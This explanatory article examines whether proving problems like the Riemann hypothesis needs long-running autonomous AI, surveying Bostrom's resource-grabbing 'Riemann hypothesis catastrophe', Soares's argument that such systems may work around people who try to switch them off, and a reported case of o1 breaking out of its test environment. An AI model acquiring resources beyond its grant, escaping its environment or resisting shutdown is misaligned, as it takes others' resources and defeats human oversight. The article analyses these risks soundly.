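# Does solving the deepest open problems in mathematics require long-running autonomous AI research?

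## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Someone gives a very capable machine one task: to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. More computing power would improve its chances, so the machine turns the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware. The best-known version is in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might follow if machines far surpassed human intelligence. Bostrom calls this kind of disaster infrastructure profusion. The person gets the proof or disproof they asked for, which is harmless in itself, but building the hardware to find it causes the disaster.

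Bostrom credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, through a passage in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reproduces the passage. In Minsky's version, the program takes over Earth's resources to build bigger supercomputers. Russell and Norvig conclude that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards once it can learn and alter itself. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the story "possibly" came from Minsky and points to a longer discussion in *Creating Friendly AI*, a 2001 text, so the story was circulating well before Bostrom's book.

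JoshuaFox observes in *Computronium* that many goals other than settling the Riemann hypothesis would lead to the same outcome, provided that extra computing power helps with them. ("Computronium" is the story's imaginary material, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.) But the Riemann hypothesis makes a good example for two reasons. Pure mathematics needs no raw materials and no cooperation from anyone, so if a machine could wreck the world over this, hardly any goal looks safe. The problem was also extremely hard, whereas a machine could settle an easy question on the hardware it already had.

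### The hypothesis

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. There are 25 primes up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million. They become rarer as numbers grow, but irregularly. The logarithmic integral, a smooth formula, estimates the number of primes up to any number x. For a million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 too high.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that the errors in such estimates are tied to the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …, where s is a complex number, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. The sum converges only on part of the plane, but mathematicians have a standard method for extending the function to the rest. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part of s is 1/2.

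If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x stays as close as possible to its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The logarithmic integral, which estimates that number, is then off by less than √x · ln x / 8π for every x from 2,657 upward. At x = 1,000,000, the bound is about 550 and the actual error is 130. Computers can check the bound for many values of x, but only a proof can establish it for all of them. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

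On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The question is therefore now also how such problems get solved. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude.

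### What the catastrophe story assumes

The story needs four assumptions at once, the catastrophe conditions.

The instruction to settle the hypothesis sets no limit on the resources a machine may use, so the machine has a reason to acquire another computer if doing so would even slightly raise its chance of success. The question does have a final answer, yes or no, but Bostrom argues that even a limited goal can leave a machine with reasons to carry on.

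A mathematics problem also becomes a problem of engineering and politics when a machine can plan actions in the outside world. A program that searches only among possible lines of a proof will never reach the step "build a factory", however good it gets, because that isn't one of its options. The story requires a machine whose plans can involve power stations, bank accounts and people.

Access to more resources is a separate matter, since a machine could draw up a perfect plan for taking over the electricity grid and have no way to carry it out. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline of the book's reasoning, lists as its own premise that the machine has the mental and physical means to bring any resource on Earth under its control. Somebody could accept everything Bostrom writes about the machine's goals and still reject that premise.

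The last assumption is that nobody can stop the machine. This needs explaining, because rebuilding a planet takes time and is hard to overlook. Perhaps the machine hid its intentions until it was too late, or had already copied itself elsewhere.

None of these conditions concerns how hard the problem is or how long the work takes. A longer argument, which people seldom spell out, connects them to difficulty. It says roughly that the deepest problems can be solved only by sustained research, so an AI system that solves them must carry on that research itself, keeping to the goal for months and deciding what to try next. A system that can do this, the argument concludes, meets most of these conditions. Each step can fail separately. A deep problem might be solved in one attempt. It might take months, with a person keeping the work going. Or an AI system might run the whole investigation on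 a fixed allowance of computing, with no way to get more.

### Some vocabulary

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Developers first train it on enormous quantities of existing text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and solve problems. Every token takes some computation, so developers count and price a model's work in tokens. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps. It uses a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, reads the result, and chooses the next step.

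A compute budget limits the tokens, machine time or money that a run may use. The outer loop is the person or program that decides which problem to attempt next, how much compute to use, what to keep and when to stop. It can be a mathematician, a short script or another language model. Much of the disagreement about the cases of 2026 is about which of these it was.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates its introduction to 2013. Lean tests whether each line follows from definitions, assumptions and results already in the system. Yates calls this a far more stringent test than asking a second language model whether the argument looks convincing. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement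 was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say experts had vetted it. Such a checker matters for this question because it lets a model make a vast number of bad attempts without anyone having to read them.

Three more terms describe ways of working. A bounded run is one attempt at a stated problem, with the compute fixed in advance and nothing carried over afterwards. The amount of compute may be very large. A research program is work on one goal over weeks or months, in which earlier results and failures determine what comes next. Long-horizon autonomous agency means that an AI system runs a research program itself, choosing subgoals and allocating resources without human decisions.

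### Four scales

A bounded run differs from long-horizon autonomous agency in at least four ways, and these can vary separately, so the difference can't be measured on a single scale.

| Scale | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One reply, complete within minutes | Months of work |
| Autonomy | A person chooses every step | The system picks its own subgoals and drops those that fail |
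| Persistence of the goal | Nothing outlasts the run | The goal and the records survive failures and restarts |
| Control over resources | A budget the system cannot change | The system can obtain more machines, money or accounts |

A thousand agents working for a day use as much machine time as one agent working for almost three years, but they can't do all the same work, because some steps need the result of the step before. The number of steps that must be done one after another is the serial depth of the work, and adding agents doesn't reduce it.

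Suppose a mathematician reduces a theorem to 40,000 separate cases and sets a language model to work through them on one rented computer, which takes eleven months. A script gives the model the cases in a fixed order, wipes its notes after each one, and shuts everything down when the rental ends. This job ranks near the top of the scale for duration but near the bottom of the other three, because the model never chooses what to do next, keeps no goal from one case to the next, and could not rent a second computer. If the same model instead had a single afternoon, a company credit card and an instruction to get the theorem proved by whatever means, the job would be much shorter but much closer to Bostrom's story.

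A report that an AI system "worked for months" on a problem is, by itself, little evidence of danger. Control over resources bears directly on the catastrophe conditions, but long-horizon autonomous agency, as defined above, involves only allocating resources, such as dividing a fixed grant of computing among subtasks. The machine in the story acquires them. None of the four scales measures whether people could stop the system, because that depends as much on the arrangements around the system as on the system itself.

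### What "require" might mean

The word "require" in the question has at least three readings, and evidence that settles one can leave another untouched.

On the strictest reading, it is impossible to solve the deepest problems without long-horizon autonomous agency. As a matter of pure logic, this is false. A Lean proof is a finite string of characters, so a simple program could go through all strings in order of length, have Lean check each one, and halt at the first that proves the theorem. It would make no plans and choose no subgoals, and a finite amount of computation would be enough for any statement that has a proof. But no one could run this search in practice. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10^2000 strings of length one thousand, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines. The strict reading is therefore worth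 discussing only if "impossible" means impossible for any machine that people could actually build. Solving one deep problem in a bounded run would then refute it as a general claim. Supporting it is much harder. Failed runs would not be enough, since a better model might succeed. It would take an argument about the problems themselves, for instance that their serial depth exceeds anything a single run could reach.

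A more moderate reading is that, at today's level of ability, bounded runs cannot solve these problems and longer autonomous work can. The right evidence would be a comparison in which the same model tries the same problem both ways with similar amounts of compute. Hardly anyone has a reason to run that experiment on a famous open problem, because once one method has worked the problem is no longer open. The available evidence is instead a collection of successes, and a success from a long run shows that the long run was sufficient but doesn't show that a shorter one would have failed. Published failures help, especially when the developer states how many problems the model attempted and with what budget. Because this reading concerns today's level of ability, any answer would have to be reassessed for the next model.

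It also matters who kept the work going. If a mathematician spent months deciding what to try and the model answered one request at a time, the case is evidence that the problem needed a research program, but not that an AI system had to run it.

In its weakest sense, "require" means that bounded runs can solve the problem but use more tokens, money or expert time than an autonomous system would. Testing this claim means comparing the resources each method uses per solved problem, including those spent on failed attempts. Developers rarely publish enough data to make this comparison.

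The consequences of refusing to build long-running autonomous systems depend on which reading is correct. On the strict reading, people who refused would give up the theorems for good. On the moderate reading, they would have to wait for better models. If autonomy is only cheaper, they could have the theorems now by paying extra, but they would face competitors who preferred not to.

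## Why did people expect the deepest problems to need sustained, goal-directed research?

Before 2026, there were two main reasons to doubt that a bounded AI run could settle the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians thought a proof would depend on theory nobody had built yet, and building theory usually takes years. Writers on AI risk argued that anything able to keep working on a hard task for that long, through repeated setbacks, would behave as if it wanted the result. The mathematicians' argument implies only a long research program, which a person could direct, and concluding that an AI system would pursue the goal itself also requires the second argument.

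### New theory

Number theorists sort open problems partly by whether existing methods look strong enough to solve them. A workshop list from the American Institute of Mathematics has a section of "big problems" that number theorists generally consider out of reach of current methods and likely to need new ideas. The section includes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the Lindelöf hypothesis, a statement about how fast the zeta function can grow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also prove the Lindelöf hypothesis.

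Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem is the usual example of sustained, goal-directed research. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and for three centuries mathematicians could prove it only for particular values of n. Then in 1986 Kenneth Ribet showed that a counterexample would contradict a conjecture linking elliptic curves (a kind of cubic equation) to modular forms (highly symmetric functions of a complex variable). Wiles spent the next seven years, mostly in secret, trying to prove enough of the conjecture to imply the theorem. He announced a proof in June 1993, but it had a gap that took him another year to repair, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, close to giving up, Wiles saw that the reason his newer method failed was what he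 needed to fix an approach he had abandoned about three years before.

This fits the definition of a research program closely. Wiles could not have planned the last step in 1986, because it depended on a failure that had not happened yet. More mathematicians might have found the gap sooner, but none of them could have learned from the newer method's failure before someone had tried it. How long the work must take is less clear, because Wiles did not work continuously for those eight years and a machine might go through the same sequence of steps much faster.

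The mathematician Terence Tao applied this reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis in March 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel asked him in the podcast interview *Terence Tao* (2026) whether a computer-checked proof would have to teach mathematicians anything. Tao replied that nobody knows, but that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they feel fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. He contrasted the hypothesis with the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough for any map if neighboring countries must differ. People proved that theorem by having a computer check an enormous number of cases, and no one has found an elegant proof since. The Riemann hypothesis did not feel like that kind of problem to Tao, unless it was false and a big enough calculation could find a zero off the critical line. He thought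 fully autonomous, one-shot attempts were the wrong approach, but he could imagine skilled people succeeding with very powerful AI tools, perhaps in a form of collaboration that did not exist yet.

Tao doubted that the AI tools of the time could do what Wiles had done in 1994. He told Patel that when two mathematicians work on a problem together, they change an idea that fails, try it again, and gradually map out what works. He compared the AI tools to jumping machines in a mountain range, which could clear walls that no human could but could not catch a handhold partway up and climb on from there. The tools retained nothing from one session to the next. By then they had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and about 600 were still open. Nearly all of the 50 had almost no literature. Tao put the success rate in systematic trials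 at 1% or 2% per problem.

Tao made one claim about what the proof would contain and another about how people would find it, and one can be right without the other. He seems to have been right about the contents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's letter announcing the proof, which describes combining "two quite different ideas". But a new connection between two areas can be brief once someone has seen it, and its novelty doesn't determine how many failures must come first. Tao himself thought AI might occasionally get lucky with a famous problem by finding a way in that everyone else had missed.

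The long time the Riemann hypothesis has gone unsolved is also weaker evidence of its depth than it seems, because relatively few people were working on it. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes the problem's intimidating legacy. Mathematicians need results every few years to sustain a career, and a decade on the Riemann hypothesis was likely to produce none.

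The Riemann hypothesis, 167 years old in 2026, was not exceptionally old for an open conjecture either. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia to estimate that conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, roughly 31% would still be open after 167 years. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the estimate, for instance because it covers only conjectures that people still remember.

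### From obstacles to wanting

The best-known statement of the argument about the machine is *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), a short essay by Nate Soares, who leads MIRI. Early language models seemed to have no drive of their own, and people had begun to ask when those who had predicted AI "agents" would admit their mistake. Soares answered that the same models were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. He considers these two shortcomings more or less the same fact.

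He says an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition does not depend on feelings or anything else that goes on inside the machine. People don't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might well start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

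The rest of the argument concerns long tasks. A system working on one sees only part of a large world, and unforeseen problems keep arising, so a plan fixed at the start will fail somewhere. To succeed anyway, the system must notice each obstacle, understand it, find a way around it, and return to the same target. If it switched targets after every setback, it would seldom reach the original one. But a system that keeps returning to one target despite obstacles meets the definition of wanting. Soares says this point seems almost tautological to him. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree.

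Soares adds, with even less argument by his own account, that the system's goal need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favored humans who left many descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and eventually invented birth control. If AI training works in a similar way, it could produce a system that pursues a goal nobody chose and is very good at getting around obstacles, including people who try to switch it off.

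This applies readily to mathematics. Proving a deep theorem takes months, and only a system that keeps returning to the theorem will get past the false lemmas and gaps that turn up on the way. By Soares's definition, a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis through its own sustained work would therefore have wanted to prove it. The definition doesn't settle what else the machine wanted or what it would have done to get it.

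### Proof steps and the outside world

Soares mentions chess as a partial exception to his remarks about the models of 2023. A chess program wins however its opponent plays, so it steers the game toward checkmate and, in the behaviorist sense, wants checkmate. A reader objected that the program would do nothing if someone flipped the board over, swapped the pieces, or refused to make its moves for it. The program is excellent at planning how to win within the game, but it has no model of the physical setting in which the game is played.

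The objection concerns a gap in the definition, which requires a wide variety of obstacles but does not specify what kinds. In a proof search, the obstacles are false lemmas, missing cases and estimates that are too weak. The system can respond by assuming less, splitting the problem differently or returning to an earlier idea. It might be unbeatable at all of this and still be unable to respond to a power cut. So being able to replan a proof does not logically imply being able to plan in the outside world.

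Mathematics also lacks much of what makes Soares's long tasks long. In another comment, he explained why a finished plan cannot replace a planner. Reality is large and chaotic, so a complete plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result and would soon be too big to write down. A proof search also has a huge number of branches, so something has to make decisions along the way. But the problem doesn't change in the meantime, even if a mathematician leaves it for a month. Lean gives the same result for the same line every time, no rival changes the goal, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. Finding a proof also looks more like design than planning, and one reader who was inclined to accept Soares's argument for planning tasks, where events keep interfering, doubted that it held for design tasks.

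A modern agent deals with more than mathematics, although the argument so far assumes otherwise. It works on a computer, where programs crash, disks fill up and token limits approach. An agent that has learned to get past whatever blocks it has no obvious reason to work around a false lemma but not a full disk. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a book by Soares and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This was a single incident in a test, and the model was doing what its task called for, but it dealt with an obstacle outside the problem it had been set, which no chess program could do.

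The same page restates the link between ability and wanting as a tendency for AI systems to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. This claim is more modest than the near-tautology of 2023, and it is testable. Whether it holds for a particular system would depend on the obstacles the system learned to overcome in training and on what it can access from where it runs.

### The replies to Soares

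Many of Soares's critics accepted that long tasks require replanning but disagreed about where it has to happen. Suppose a person asks a model which action would produce the most of some outcome X, carries out the answer, and asks again whenever something goes wrong. Together they will overcome many obstacles. Yet the model would answer just as readily about another outcome Y, so it is odd to say that it wants X. Soares's point about the oversized plan does not rule out this arrangement, because nobody needs the whole plan in advance. One commenter saw no important difference between asking once and asking many times as events unfold. A mathematician who brings a model one lemma at a time works this way.

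A related objection is that "want" changes meaning partway through the argument. If a model wants X only in the sense that it proposes good, adaptable strategies for X when prompted, then people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk rely on wants that people can neither control nor test for. Defenders of Soares replied that a system that wanted whatever its prompt specified would be very safe but would still want something, and that he claims no more than that in his title. This makes the title defensible, but a machine whose goal anyone can replace with a sentence fits the catastrophe story poorly. To argue that such systems are dangerous, Soares also needs his claim that training leaves them with unintended targets, which the essay supports mostly by comparison with human evolution.

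Other critics pointed out that a whole can pursue a goal that its parts do not share. Corporations follow plans for decades, though their employees at any given time may care about little beyond their own tasks. Similarly, a program that calls a language model thousands of times could pursue a goal even if the model has no memory of it between calls. A more sympathetic reader answered that one should then judge the program and the model as a single system, which might be goal-directed in a worrying way even if the model alone is not. Waiting for a person to clear each obstacle is also slow, so as problems get harder, developers will be under pressure to let the system clear more of them. For mathematics, this shifts the argument to the program that calls the model. Something has to keep the work going, but a short script can do that by restarting the model after every failure, without being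 able to generate new ideas itself.

The critics also considered an oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions. One suggested that a good oracle could lay out the whole design of a fusion power plant, including project management, without having goals of its own. Another found this less comforting, because an oracle that good would have to foresee obstacles and revise its plans internally, much as an agent does openly. Neither could point to a system that settled the matter. Someone else asked Soares for predictions that would distinguish his theory from its rivals, and offered a forecast about AI-written novels as an example of long work without general goal-directedness. The response was that nobody yet knew how to measure whether a system is still "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement. The lack of a measure matters for mathematics too, because people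 can disagree about whether a model that proves a famous theorem is a very good tool or a system that pursued a goal until it succeeded.

In a later review of Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes restated its main point more clearly. An investor complains that AI cannot yet found and run a company, while a worried observer is relieved that AI does not pursue long-term goals on its own. Both have noticed the same limitation, so solving the investor's problem will remove the observer's reason for relief. Byrnes thought this point was important but far from new, and he voted against including the essay in a selection of the best posts of 2023 because it ignored well-known ways to avoid the problem. An AI system might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and integrity could prevail when the two conflict. It might also be possible to design the system's desire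 to finish its task so that it never makes resisting people attractive. People could also decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals autonomously, for example by keeping humans in the loop, though Byrnes acknowledged that this would require resisting economic pressure.

### Choosing what to compute

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that autonomy makes AI more efficient. The essay responds to a proposal to make AI safe by confining it to information. These "Tool AIs" would classify, predict and advise, while humans approved and carried out every action. Branwen expects them to lose to "Agent AIs", which act on their own, partly for economic reasons, since a system that waits for human approval is slow. Agents should also be better at thinking, because thinking well involves choosing which examples to learn from, how long to work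 on a question, what to look up and which experiment to run next. A system that has learned to choose well will get more out of the same hardware than one that processes whatever people feed it.

In mathematics, how computing time is divided among approaches could decide whether a proof is found. Suppose ten approaches to a theorem look equally promising, but only one works, and it needs 50 hours of computing. With a budget of 100 hours, an equal split gives each approach 10 hours and produces no proof. Giving each approach 5 hours, then another 45 to the one making progress, produces the proof with 5 hours left. This relies on early signs being informative, which they are not always, as when Wiles gave up on the approach that finally worked for Fermat's Last Theorem.

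The budget in this example never grows, though, and it makes no difference who chooses among the ten partial results. A person could do it, and so could a script if a program could score partial progress, which Tao named as something mathematicians do not know how to do. Critics of Branwen similarly objected that choosing training examples or tuning a neural network is a long way from full autonomy. One added that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, where the model chooses nothing. Branwen's argument is strongest as a prediction that developers will want to hand over these choices, and it supports the weakest sense of "require", in which autonomy just saves money and time.

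*Tools want to become agents* instead considers what a tool would recommend if someone asked it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they already have. The tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most powerful, so the best plan would probably use it heavily. Someone who asked how to settle the Riemann hypothesis might be advised to leave the tool running. They could refuse, and even if they agreed, the plan as described would use only resources they control, whereas the machine in the catastrophe story takes other people's resources.

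### Forecasts before the proof

Forecasters expected AI to bring forward a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but by much less than it did. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, put the proof in the 2040s as recently as July and near 2035 right before Alpöge's announcement. He assumes that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026, because many users seldom update their predictions. In the meantime OpenAI had published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000 (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). By mid-September, Manon Bischoff was reporting mathematicians' guesses about which problem would be solved next (*Which million-dollar math problem could AI solve next?*, 2026).

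These forecasters already expected much faster progress than the historical record suggests. With a half-life of 100 years, a conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved within nine years. If 2035 was the forecasters' median date, they put that chance at 50%. Claude was more conservative. Peter Wildeford posted an exchange in which the model gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The half-life alone implies almost 0.08% for any 40 days. The comparison is rough because Claude was judging one particular level of effort, but its estimate allowed for little or no effect of AI on the odds. It later recognized that its biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

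These numbers show when people expected a proof, but very little about how they expected it to be found. Forecasters could have given 2035 for different reasons. One might have thought the problem needed years of autonomous research, and that AI systems would manage this by the early 2030s. Another might have expected a single prompt to be enough after models had improved for another decade, and a third might have expected a human mathematician to find the proof with better tools.

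Some questions did specify who had to do the work. Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI system "operating independently" would solve a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a quarter of the probability before 2030. These dates include the time needed for academic publishing. A bounded run and a year of self-directed research would both count as independent, so even this question did not require long-horizon autonomous agency. Another Metaculus user, isinlor (2020), asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, and the forecast at one point stood at 38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* used a looser question, the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027,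 2030 and 2040, which includes both an AI working alone and one helping a mathematician.

A tiny play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, came closer to separating the possibilities. It gave 75% to no proof, 20% to a collaboration between humans and AI, 3% to an AI model and 1.7% to humans alone. Its few traders thought collaboration nearly seven times as likely as AI alone. Tao leaned the same way in March, when he told Patel that hybrids of humans and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. Both views concern who directs the research. To learn how much forecasters thought autonomy mattered, someone would have had to ask them for two probabilities, one for a proof if AI systems could make only bounded runs and one for a proof if they could also work on their own for months.

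## How far does a single prompt with a fixed budget go?

OpenAI announced four batches of mathematical results between February and October 2026, all from models it had not yet released. In February, its researchers guided the model between attempts. By October, most results came from a single agent working from a single prompt. OpenAI also gave a rough count of the problems the model had attempted, so outsiders could estimate how often bounded runs succeed and how much the failures add to the cost.

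### First Proof and the unit distance problem

In February, mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models. The models solved more than half of the questions with varying levels of autonomy, according to *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The mathematicians had picked questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. They already knew the answers, but at least a couple of the questions had been open for years before they solved them.

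OpenAI tried all ten questions and, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. It had initially been confident in another proof but later changed its mind. The model was still in training that week, and it solved two questions at first and at least three more as training continued. Researchers sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. They also asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented, and for some questions they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

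When people suggest retrying a promising strategy, they carry information from one attempt to the next, which a bounded run by definition excludes. OpenAI's entry was closer to a very short research program in which people guided successive attempts. As evidence about success rates, though, First Proof has an advantage over everything OpenAI published later that year, because outsiders chose the problems and OpenAI released its attempts at all of them, including the failures.

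In May, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which was about 80 years old. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A straight row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives more. Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better than the grid, meaning that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε.

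Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that the construction starts from a lattice of points in a higher dimension, where extra symmetries put more pairs at the same distance, and then maps the lattice down to the plane. According to breakingmath's *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?*, Erdős's grid already depended on the arithmetic of sums of two squares, and the model replaced this with a more powerful structure from number theory. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in geometry. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, soon improved on the construction.

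The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, thought that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches a person might dismiss as a waste of time. He credited "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of technical methods. According to the older argument, deep problems demand patience. Here the model showed patience by following one line of thought to its end, without having to return to the problem week after week.

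### Ten advances and $2,000

On August 1 OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra, its next major model. They included the first improvement since 1978 to a limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and a group (an algebraic description of symmetries) that finite permutations cannot approximate. Group theorists had not known whether such a group existed. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

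Accounts of the cost differ by a factor of ten. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* carries a Forbes report putting the total cost of all ten results at $2,000. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, wrote that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each. OpenAI priced the "total number of tokens" for "these problems" at about $2,000, using the rates for Sol, one of its public models. That figure covers the whole set, so the average was about $200 per problem. Willison's statement is literally true, but it makes the work sound ten times as expensive as it was.

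The figure also covers only the successes. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, called the number of attempts "the missing number". Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the team had tried other major problems without success, but said it hadn't spent much on each one and could have used far more computing. In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, passed on a rumor that the team had tried something like 500 problems to get its ten solutions. He didn't know how close the source was to OpenAI but found the number plausible. If the number is right and each failure also cost $200, OpenAI spent about $100,000, or $10,000 per result.

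Anthropic's Levent Alpöge then ran Claude Fable, which was already public, on the same ten problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Alpöge's report that Claude had solved five of them after 24 hours. Alpöge described the runs as totally autonomous, with a generic prompt, no internet access and precautions against leaked information. Claude's argument was essentially the same as Astra's on only one of the five, a question about the volume of convex shapes. Mowshowitz also quotes a claim that Claude Fable and Sol had each proved the existence of the unusual group in an ordinary chat window.

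Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor, and Harvey wanted a public like-for-like comparison before drawing conclusions. Still, Claude's arguments differ from Astra's, which is good evidence that Claude did not just copy the proofs. If a generic prompt was enough for half the list, those results did not depend on expert hints or on equipment that only OpenAI had. Alpöge did have the advantage of knowing that all ten problems were within reach of a model, because OpenAI had just shown it. Mowshowitz concluded that the barrier is often asking the right question and leaving the model to work on it. Choosing the question is part of the outer loop, and people did it in both cases.

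### The October release

On October 6 OpenAI released several hundred results from an internal model, which had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems with results, spread over 722 papers, which is a success rate of 9.3%. In March, Tao had put the rate in systematic trials at 1% or 2%, and Calegari's rumor implies 2% for August, though each figure comes from a different set of problems.

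OpenAI said that most of the results in its release came from giving one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Scientific American, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), said "almost all" and contrasted this with the 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes solution. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI stated that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The most famous result in the release, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure.

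Some of the October results are only partial. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems, about 234, as fully solved. For another 27%, about 100, the model had settled only special cases, and the rest were other kinds of partial progress. The unit distance result was a counterexample, but counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results. The others were general arguments, which suggests that bounded runs can do more than find a clever object that breaks a conjecture.

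Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), summarizing a report by The Verge, noted that by October 8 OpenAI had formalized 300 top-line results in Lean and had 719 manuscripts in its public repository. The widely repeated figure of 42% is the ratio of these two numbers. It doesn't translate directly into a share of the 372 problems, because there were nearly two manuscripts per problem. OpenAI had also withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, which probably explains why some counts were 722 and others 719. Leech and colleagues counted 14 further papers that needed repairs and considered this normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

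The count of results has changed since the original release and stood at 377 by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On November 23, OpenAI added a proof that VP and VNP are different, hours after Anthropic released its own, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP. OpenAI's count of about 4,000 attempts is for the original release, so dividing a later total by it would give a misleading success rate.

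### What the failures add

The three-hour average covers only runs that produced a result. There were 4,000 attempts and 372 results, or about 10.8 attempts per result. If failed runs used as much computing on average as successful ones, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. By the rough conversion above, that is about $1,100 to $10,800 per result.

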